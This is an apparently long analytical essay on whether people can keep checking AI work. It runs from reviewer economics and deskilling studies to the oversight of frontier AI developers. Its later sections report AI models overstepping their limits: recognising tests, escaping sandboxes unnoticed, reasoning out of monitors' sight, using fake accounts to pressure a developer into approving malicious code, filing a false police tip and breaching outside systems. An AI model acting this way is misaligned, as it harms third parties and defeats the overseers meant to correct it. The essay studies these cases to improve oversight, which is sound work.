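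Better AI doesn't necessarily make its work easier to check. Airport screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones, and Feigh expects the same of people who check AI. If so, people may catch a smaller share of an AI system's mistakes when it makes fewer of them. Feigh also cites a study in which seeing the AI's reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones.

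In a survey cited in rawveg's *Botsitting*, 6,000 office workers in the US, Britain and Australia said that AI saved them 11 hours a week, and that they spent 6.4 hours a week giving it context, supervising it and cleaning up its output. Both figures are rough, because workers estimated them from memory and because Glean, the company behind the survey, sells AI tools. The 6.4 hours also include work other than checking. But at that rate, someone who used AI six times as much would spend almost all of a 40-hour week on these tasks.

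Many people would presumably check AI work less before they became unable to check it. In *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, Lockey and Gillespie (2025) report that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. The figure doesn't show how often they did so or how much was at stake.

### Why a sensible worker may stop checking

It is tempting to put this down to laziness or misplaced trust. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show that neither is necessary. In their model, a worker can do a task by hand, give it to AI and check the result, or give it to AI and not check. A worker who finds a mistake redoes the task. If the worker gives the task to AI, the chance that it ends up right is

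p_a + (1 − p_a) · φ · p_w

Here p_a is the chance that the AI gets the task right, p_w is the chance that the worker does, and φ is the share of the AI's mistakes that the worker catches by checking. Without a check, φ is 0.

The worker and the employer value the result differently. In the paper's main example, success is worth 14 more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the employer, and the employer bears 30% of the burden of the worker's effort. Suppose doing the task by hand takes 2 in effort from the worker and succeeds 75% of the time, while using the AI requires no effort and succeeds 65% of the time. A worker who hands over the task without checking loses 1.4 from the lower success rate but saves 2 in effort, for a net gain of 0.6. The employer loses 2.6 from the lower success rate and recovers only 0.6 from the saved effort, for a net loss of 2.

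To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes that a worker either checks fully or not at all, and that checking lowers the worker's payoff by 1. The table compares a weak checker, who catches 25% of the AI's mistakes when they check, with a strong checker, who catches 40%. Each does whatever is best for them.

| AI's success rate | Weak checker | Tasks done right | Strong checker | Tasks done right |
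|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Works by hand | 75% | Uses AI and checks | 72% |
| 61% | Uses AI, doesn't check | 61% | Uses AI and checks | 73% |
| 70% | Uses AI, doesn't check | 70% | Uses AI and checks | 79% |
| 71% | Uses AI, doesn't check | 71% | Uses AI, doesn't check | 71% |

When the AI improves from 60% to 61%, the weak checker stops working by hand, and the share of tasks done right falls by 14 percentage points. The employer is then worse off than with no AI until the AI reaches about 73%. When the AI improves from 70% to 71%, the strong checker stops looking for mistakes because they have become too rare to be worth the effort. When Huang and colleagues let workers choose how carefully to check, the strong checker's change becomes gradual, but the weak checker's remains abrupt.

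The real-world illustration uses one clinician's readings of chest X-rays. The clinician was right on 17 of 38 cases alone and 15 with AI, and took about a third less time with AI. A difference of two cases could easily be chance, so the example shows how to fit the model to data but doesn't confirm the model.

People in this model have enough time to check the AI's work. They stop because checking takes effort on their part while the employer gets most of the benefit, so unchecked work doesn't prove that checkers are scarce. Employers could pay for checks. With the AI at 71%, a bonus of 0.02 would be enough to get the strong checker to resume, and each check would be worth about 1.9 to the employer. But an employer can only reward a check it can see, and a careless approval looks the same as a careful one, as with silent approvals in code review.

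### Whether people who use AI lose their skill

Paying people to check doesn't help if they no longer know how. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to handle the cases the machine can't, but takes away the practice that would prepare them. The first people to monitor an automated plant use skills they learned by running it by hand, but their replacements won't have those skills. Catalini and colleagues express this idea as an equation in their law for experience.

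The most widely cited evidence on whether AI weakens people's skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had 28 years of experience on average, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

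A fall of that size would matter to patients, but AI may not have caused it. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity to see patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled. Patients in the second period may have had fewer growths to find, or the doctors may have hurried. The study has no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers an important gap.

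In the second period of the same study, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. AI raises detection in most trials, so something other than the doctors' skill had probably changed, though a loss of skill that AI only partly made up for would also explain the result.

A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of patients before they had AI, 31.5% while they used it and 30.0% afterwards. Allowing for chance, the change from the first period to the last could be anything from a fall of about 4 percentage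 points to a rise of about 2. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors may have been less attentive on days without AI because they were used to having it on other days, and that this effect might fade once the AI is gone.

Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors for three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in colonoscopies done without AI, and the others showed no significant change.

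There is little evidence that using AI makes trained doctors permanently worse. But the doctors studied were all still performing colonoscopies, with or without AI. The studies don't cover people who only approve a machine's work for years, or who never learned to do the work themselves.

### Where the next checkers will come from

People usually learn to judge work in their first jobs, so a fall in entry-level hiring could later leave too few people able to check AI work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) looked for such a fall in records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after accounting for firm-wide changes. Experienced workers saw no such decline.

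The economists' August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, puts the gap at 19%. This does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. According to *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, the gap was 15% a year earlier on the same measure, and it comes more from reduced hiring than from layoffs. The article also lists the economists' caveats that the gap shrinks when they control for education, that part of it began before generative AI was widespread, and that it is larger in ADP's data than in some national surveys.

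Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in public data. Employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by about 13% in the most exposed industries and rose by about 9% in others. After allowing for what happened to older workers, the relative fall was about 16%. The same calculation gives falls of 15% for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 18% for 2008–09, long before generative AI. In those recessions, however, older workers in the exposed industries also lost ground, which they have not done this time. A separate household survey gives a fall of 12%, or only 2% if the data are combined differently.

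Studies of individual firms disagree too. Meng and Chen cite research that found slower junior hiring at US firms that adopted AI, but also a Danish study that found no such effect and a study that linked an AI coding tool to more entry-level hiring of software engineers. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in US graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. Exposed occupations could still be hiring fewer beginners if graduates are finding other work. A graduate who manages a restaurant instead of becoming an accountant isn't unemployed, but doesn't gain the experience needed to audit an AI system's accounts later.

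Even if AI caused the whole gap, a shortage of experienced people would develop slowly. Suppose a reviewer needs ten years of experience and then works for thirty more, and every new group of entrants is 19% smaller. The number of reviewers would not change for the first ten years. After twenty, a third of reviewers would come from the smaller groups, so there would be about 6% fewer reviewers than otherwise. If employers stopped hiring beginners completely, there would be a third fewer after twenty years. The software company that set out to double its output tripled its pull requests within about two years. For the next decade, growth in the amount of AI work is likely to matter much more than a fall in the number of people who can check it.

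Payroll records may understate the problem, though, because a firm might hire as many beginners as before and still train fewer good reviewers. 冷眸 points out that AI now does many of the searches, first drafts and spreadsheets that beginners used to learn from.

A firm could also lose its reviewers more quickly. Tate and Yang (2026), in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, warn that expert reviewers may resign because of the workload, leaving junior colleagues who trust AI more and approve its work faster. The risk is plausible, but they don't measure how often this happens.

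### Whether tools make people better checkers

Employers could also help each checker do more. When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit over a debt, a US court can rule for the creditor by default, but someone should first check that the paperwork supports the claim. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers with an AI assistant took 24% to 34% less time, enough to handle roughly a third to a half more cases. They also made 62% fewer errors on one requirement and about 50% fewer on two others.

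The results were less encouraging when people had to judge AI systems' answers to difficult questions. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on tasks such as spotting deception or an unsafe plan. Unassisted committees of three raters were right 62.5% of the time and the AI was right 65.3% of the time, but the committees and the AI often failed on different questions. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two AI models from different companies. This is evidence that a person can be a more independent check than a second AI, even when the person is no more accurate, and it is more direct than the evidence from earlier studies.

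Raters had less of that advantage when the AI assisted them. On questions the AI got wrong, raters working alone were right 36.7% of the time, while raters who saw three possible answers suggested by the AI were right only 20.6% of the time. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because assisted raters did better on questions the AI got right. An employer who measured only overall accuracy would not notice that its human checkers had become much worse at catching the AI's errors. These comparisons don't prove that the assistance caused the drop, and specialists might resist a wrong suggestion better than paid raters. The court reviewers may have done better because they could compare a date or a balance with the documents in front of them.

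People also notice different problems than AI does. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments by teams of AI agents and one person. Between 8% and 18% of all corrections came from the person catching mistakes that others had made. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person looked at the plots and noticed when a result made no scientific sense.

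### Checking a sample instead of everything

The best reply to worries about a shortage is that people can check a random sample instead of everything. If a share p of all items is defective, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 299, this is just under 5%, which is why the software team described earlier needed about 300 clean checks to be 95% confident that its fault rate was below 1%. The required sample is the same size whether the AI produced a hundred thousand items or ten billion. At ten minutes each, 299 checks take about 50 hours. If the reviewer found one defect, reaching the same conclusion would take a total of 473 checks with no other defects.

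For ordinary work, this is a strong argument that human checking need not grow with AI output. But the sample needed grows quickly as the acceptable defect rate falls.

| Defect rate to rule out | Items to check, with no defect found | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 5,000 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 500,000 hours, or about 280 working years |

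The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every defect they see. If they catch only half, a clean sample of 299 rules out defect rates of 2% or more, rather than 1% or more. Shi and colleagues measured a catch rate of 36.7% for unassisted raters, which would raise that threshold to 2.7%, and 20.6% for assisted raters, which would raise it to about 5%. Sampling greatly reduces the number of checkers an employer needs, but it makes their skill more important.

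The number of catastrophes usually matters, not their share of the work. Suppose an employer wants to be 95% sure that a large batch contains fewer than ten dangerous items. If the batch contains ten, checking a random share f of it will miss them all with a probability of about (1 − f)¹⁰. To bring that down to 5%, the employer has to check about 26% of the batch. To be 95% sure that there isn't even one dangerous item, it has to check 95%. These shares don't shrink as the batch grows, so ten times as much AI work requires ten times as much checking, as the first view holds.

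Employers can do better than random sampling if dangerous items are easy to recognise. Suppose a million items include 1,000 dangerous ones, and a filter picks out 10,000 items that contain 900 of them. Reviewers can then find 90% of the dangerous items by checking 1% of the work. The other 100 are among the remaining 990,000 items, and they are probably the ones that look most normal. A larger sample doesn't help if someone has disguised a bad item so well that a careful reviewer would approve it.

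### How to tell whether checking capacity is shrinking

Employers could measure how well reviewers check AI work by planting known faults in it and counting how many they catch. Airports already test screeners this way, by adding images of fake weapons to real scans. If reviewers catch about 70% of faults, a test with 100 planted faults would measure their catch rate to within about nine percentage points. Planting faults regularly would also make faults more common, which might keep reviewers alert.

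People's capacity to check AI work would be shrinking if reviewers with the same years of experience caught fewer planted faults each year than the year before, or if new reviewers took longer to reach the standard of earlier ones. A fall in the number of junior employees would be a weaker sign, because those who remain might learn faster. An AI tool would be increasing that capacity if reviewers who used it took less time per fault and still caught as many of the AI's mistakes. The employer could sometimes test reviewers without the tool to find out whether they had come to depend on it.

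Training needs a similar test. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better on their own. With so few doctors, the result may reflect differences between individuals more than the effect of the training. A larger trial could assign beginners at random to train with or without AI, then have both groups work unaided and check AI output that contains planted faults, since doing the work and checking it may need different training.

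## Whether the most capable AI systems and their developers can be checked

Reviewers of code and contracts check what an AI system has produced, and if they miss an error, the firm can usually fix it later. Relying on later fixes doesn't work for a system that could help someone build a biological weapon or covertly sabotage the research meant to keep its successors safe. Someone has to assess such a system before it does that kind of harm, which means checking the system itself and the company that built it.

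### What a developer claims in a risk report

Some developers now publish their own assessments of these dangers. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, covers misaligned models in high-stakes settings, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic worries most about the models its own staff use, because those models could tamper with the company's systems, for example by deliberately doing safety research badly or copying themselves to outside computers.

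Three kinds of evidence support a claim that the risk is low. Capability tests measure how much a model can do when it tries, and a poor result suggests that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe. Behaviour tests put the model in a situation where it could do harm, such as finding a password it has no permission to use, and show whether it would. Monitoring uses software, often another AI model, to check records of the model's actions in actual use and flag suspicious ones so that someone can step in.

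Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade its oversight methods. Much of the rest of its argument depends on this claim. Anthropic has seen no severe hidden misalignment, but that is reassuring only if its methods would have revealed it. The company acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

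Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in an automatic filter, which it had not noticed earlier and which affected its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

### Why METR agreed, and how far

METR, the nonprofit that measures AI time horizons, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

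METR's reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light, since METR worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

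METR reasonably relied on limited capability. A model that loses track of a complicated job after a few days probably can't run a long secret operation, whatever its aims. Its aims are harder to establish, because a misaligned model that behaves well produces the same records as a well-aligned one.

METR's reviews of the research-automation part of these reports have also been mixed. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February edition, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August edition, agreed that the risk was low, but METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

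*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's account of how much AI had sped up its research. Anthropic told the public that the research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. Neither version was false, but only readers of the private one could see how close the estimate was to 2.

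### What happens when models are no longer too weak

The limited capability of current models is a good reason for calm, but it won't last. To see how much depends on it, suppose the chance of a catastrophe is the chance that a model would attempt one, times the chance that it is capable enough to cause one, times the chance that safeguards fail. The numbers below are invented.

| | Would attempt it | Able enough | Safeguards fail | Chance of catastrophe |
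|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10% | 1% | 30% | 0.03% |
| Strong model, same safeguards | 10% | 50% | 30% | 1.5% |
| Strong model, better safeguards | 10% | 50% | 0.6% | 0.03% |

Once the model is capable enough, the risk grows fiftyfold, and the safeguards have to fail one-fiftieth as often to bring it back to its earlier level. In practice this estimate is probably too optimistic, because a more capable model should also be better at getting past safeguards.

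Evaluators may not notice exactly when this happens. At the current pace, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices about what to measure. But METR needed other evidence to reach that judgement, including some from Anthropic. METR's main kind of evidence is therefore also running out, and developers will have to rely more on tests of behaviour and on monitoring.

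### When a model recognises a test

Behaviour tests have their own problem, evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

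Suppose a model would misbehave in 1% of real situations but always behaves well when it suspects a test, and that it suspects 96% of tests. Only 40 out of 1,000 tests then show how it behaves in real use. The chance that all 1,000 come out clean is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, compared with about 1 in 23,000 if the model never suspected a test. Getting the 299 clean checks that rule out a 1% fault rate would take about 7,500 tests, because only 4% of them count.

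The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently because of its suspicions. Considering that something might be a test is also weaker than believing that it is one. And if the model were just as suspicious in ordinary use, its test results would carry over quite well. Still, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI says that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested.

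A dispute between Anthropic and AISI shows how this makes the evidence harder to interpret. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with real internet access and without its usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being in an evaluation. If the reason is awareness, the newer models may be no safer, and the scores look the same under both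 explanations.

Making tests safer can make this worse, because a test without the real internet is probably easier for a model to tell from real use. AISI had provided internet access so that models would have the tools a real attacker has. After the incident, it paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring that let it resume most of its work around the start of October. People outside the tests clearly need that protection.

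### How long it takes to notice

The remaining way to check these systems is to monitor them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the AISI study behind the December figures, finds that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

One of these properties is that models write down their reasoning, which a monitor can read. The more a model can work out without writing, the less there is for a monitor to read. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier models could only manage problems that would take about 6 minutes.

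AISI also tested models in simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach, with a monitor that saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI again used a pre-release version without its safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, and AISI still considers monitoring useful, though it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

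Monitoring can also fail because nobody looks in time. On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. *Fortune* and *The Business Times* covered the case in October. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably took up little of detectives' time, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The delay matters more than the tip, because a model that did something similar every day would have done it about sixty times before anyone stepped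 in. Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so watching only the most powerful ones would be a mistake.

An earlier incident took even longer to discover. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a fourth case, from January, which the company found only in August while gathering records to share with METR, an outside reviewer.

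Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records. A first pass picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. People would have needed about 430 working years to review them at five minutes each, so AI review was the only realistic option. The scan found the four known cases again and no others as serious. That is somewhat reassuring, but a search that catches only half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time. Correlated errors are also most likely when Claude checks Claude, as it did here.

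Anthropic has since made two changes that should shorten the delay or remove the danger. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It also runs a filter, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that looks for attempts to break out of a test environment. The filter blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Whether distrust is already holding models back

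If developers can't establish that their best models are safe, they may decide not to release them. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer think their strongest internal models can be safely released. According to Axios, these models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think these problems can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

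OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

This is the most direct evidence so far that a lack of trust limits what the public gets from AI. But it rests on what insiders told journalists, and companies have other reasons to hold a model back. The model may cost too much to run for millions of customers, or a rival might learn from its answers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes Model 2, which Anthropic was using only internally in July. Anthropic said it was only slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, so there may have been little to gain from selling it.

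A company can also profit from keeping its best model in-house, by using it to improve its models faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, although METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

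The conditions under which a company later releases the model would help show which explanation is right. If the company is withholding it for safety, it should be able to name the test the model has to pass. If it releases the model as soon as chips get cheaper or a competitor catches up, safety was probably not the reason. In either case, the company's own staff and agents keep using the model, the situation that most worries Anthropic in its risk report.

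### Who can check a developer

Whether an outside check is worth much depends on what the checker can see, what it can compel, and whether it has enough people.

| Checker | What it can see | What it can compel | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Internal systems at Anthropic, by invitation | Nothing | Six people with this access |
| AISI | Models before release, by agreement | Nothing | The largest government team in its field, by its own account |
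| US government | Models up to 30 days before release, if developers agree | Withdrawal, through export controls | Unclear |
| European Commission | Models it chooses to evaluate | Fines and limits on sale in the EU | Small for the task |

METR now has the most access of any outside evaluator. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessment team, and that it would have no veto over the risk analysis they publish. METR also studied research speed at the company between 12 August and 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and took no payment for the roughly 1,100 hours of work.

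The public sees less of the evidence than METR does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean that everyone else has to trust METR instead of checking Anthropic themselves.

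*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also considers METR too small and points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

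Gyges is right about authority. The charge about independence seems weaker, since METR keeps publishing findings that Anthropic must have disliked. But publishing them didn't oblige Anthropic to do anything. Anthropic can also change its own commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, cites Nathan Calvin's criticism that the company's latest safety policy drops its earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. Embedded access is also still rare, although METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot that also included Google, Meta and OpenAI.

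The US government has less routine access but has intervened far more forcefully. In June, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government can examine top models for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, an analysis in *Lawfare* called the result a de facto licensing system.

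So the US can stop a release, but outsiders don't know what grounds it would use. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House decided not to publish the framework, and in November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to share information about it. Outsiders also can't judge whether the testers have the people or the methods they need. A framework tied to release also does little about a model that a company uses only internally.

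The EU has the clearest legal powers. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission may open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

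These investigations may show how far the powers reach. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, including the tests in which the incidents happened. A shortage of staff may limit enforcement more than the scope of the law does. The Commission's AI Office had only about 125 people in 2025, and their work ranged from funding research to enforcing the whole AI Act. The office is also competing for experts with the companies it oversees.

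METR can look inside one company but has no power to stop anything the company does. The two governments can stop a release, though they may know much less about the model. A stronger arrangement would give evaluators a right to the kind of access METR has, and require a regulator to act on what they find.

### What would justify trusting a stronger model

A blind trial of the developer's auditors would be better evidence than more clean test results, which won't be enough if the model recognises most of the tests. An outside group could train some models to misbehave in secret, mix them with normal ones, and ask the auditors to tell them apart. If the auditors caught 20 out of 20, they could be 95% confident of catching at least 86% of similar models. Anthropic already cites experience with models it trained to misbehave, but their misbehaviour wasn't subtle, so catching it is weak evidence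 that auditors would catch a model that hides its aims. Even a good blind trial would have a similar limitation, because a real problem may not resemble anything the trainers thought of.

Developers could test their monitoring in a similar way, by staging harmless violations during normal work without warning the people on duty. They should publish how many violations they caught and how quickly. Detection within ten minutes would be fast enough for an agent that needs a day to do lasting damage. If an action would cause irreversible harm, the monitor has to block it beforehand, so the developer would need to show how often the monitor succeeds.

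Evidence about a model's behaviour would also be stronger if it came from a random sample of real use, including records from before the audit was announced. Outside reviewers should pick the sample themselves and see it unredacted, even if they can publish only their conclusions. If the model behaves the same way in that sample as in the tests, it matters much less whether it can tell when it is being tested.

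How much of this evidence a developer needs depends on what the model will have access to. A model that drafts reports on an isolated computer requires much less than one that can change how the developer trains its next model. With enough evidence, the developer could reasonably extend a stronger model's access in steps, starting with work that people can undo.

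## Whether more capability reduces the need for governance or moves it

Evaluators and regulators struggle to decide how far to trust a new model partly because they lack time, information and expertise. More capable AI could supply some of each, both for this problem and for many others that people now handle with permits, inspectors and treaties. If it did, the need for governance would shrink as AI improves. But AI might instead reduce the need for governance in one area and create it in another, so that most of the burden moves.

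### The case for reduction

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research nonprofit Forethought, calls AI progress the greatest driver of existential risk today, but argues that some uses of AI could help people manage that risk. It singles out tools that help people foresee problems, tools that help groups cooperate, and tools aimed at a specific danger such as a pandemic.

Better information can make a blanket rule unnecessary. Suppose 1,000 laboratories each order synthetic DNA, ten of the orders are dangerous, and nobody can tell which. A cautious government has to review all 1,000. If AI screening narrows the list to 50 orders that include all ten, the government can let the other 950 go ahead without review and keep the public just as safe.

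Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that people should speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as air filtration against viruses or software proven to lack certain flaws. He calls this approach d/acc, for defensive acceleration. He argues that people who can protect themselves have less need for a powerful authority to protect them. A city with very clean indoor air, for instance, would need fewer quarantine orders.

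AI agents might also let people settle conflicts that now require a regulator. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, people would find any deal that made them all better off. Suppose night flights earn an airline $20,000 a month and bother 1,000 households, each of which would pay up to $30 a month to stop them. If every household paid $25, the airline would make $5,000 more by cancelling the flights. But if negotiating costs each household an evening worth $40, there will be no deal, and a regulator has to set a curfew by guessing how much the households value quiet. An agent that negotiates for $1 would leave each household $4 better off. Séb Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) applies this reasoning to a world with AGI.

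Easier negotiation leaves some problems unsolved in this example. Any household can tell its agent to claim that the noise is no bother and let the neighbours pay. If 400 households do so, the other 600 would each have to pay more than $33 to match what the flights earn, and silence is worth less than that to them. Someone still has to decide whether residents have a right to quiet and enforce whatever the agents agree. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to create new problems, for example by flooding markets with offers.

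Forethought hopes that automated negotiation could help AI companies and countries find alternatives to racing each other. Its *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) responds to the worry that building negotiation tools would speed up AI in general by arguing that they seem peripheral to core AI progress. That seems right for the tools themselves, but not for the more capable models they would run on.

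### Why the need might only move

More capable AI helps attackers as well as defenders. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Their letter also said that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Defenders may still fall behind if they take longer to install a fix than attackers take to exploit the flaw.

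Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may slow AI's benefits but speed up its risks. A useful product needs every step to work, while an attacker may need only one to fail. Suppose a hospital depends on ten systems, each with a 1% chance a year of being successfully attacked. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is about 10%, and it rises to about 26% if AI raises the chance for each system to 3%. Meanwhile, a drug that AI designed for the hospital's patients still has to go through years of trials.

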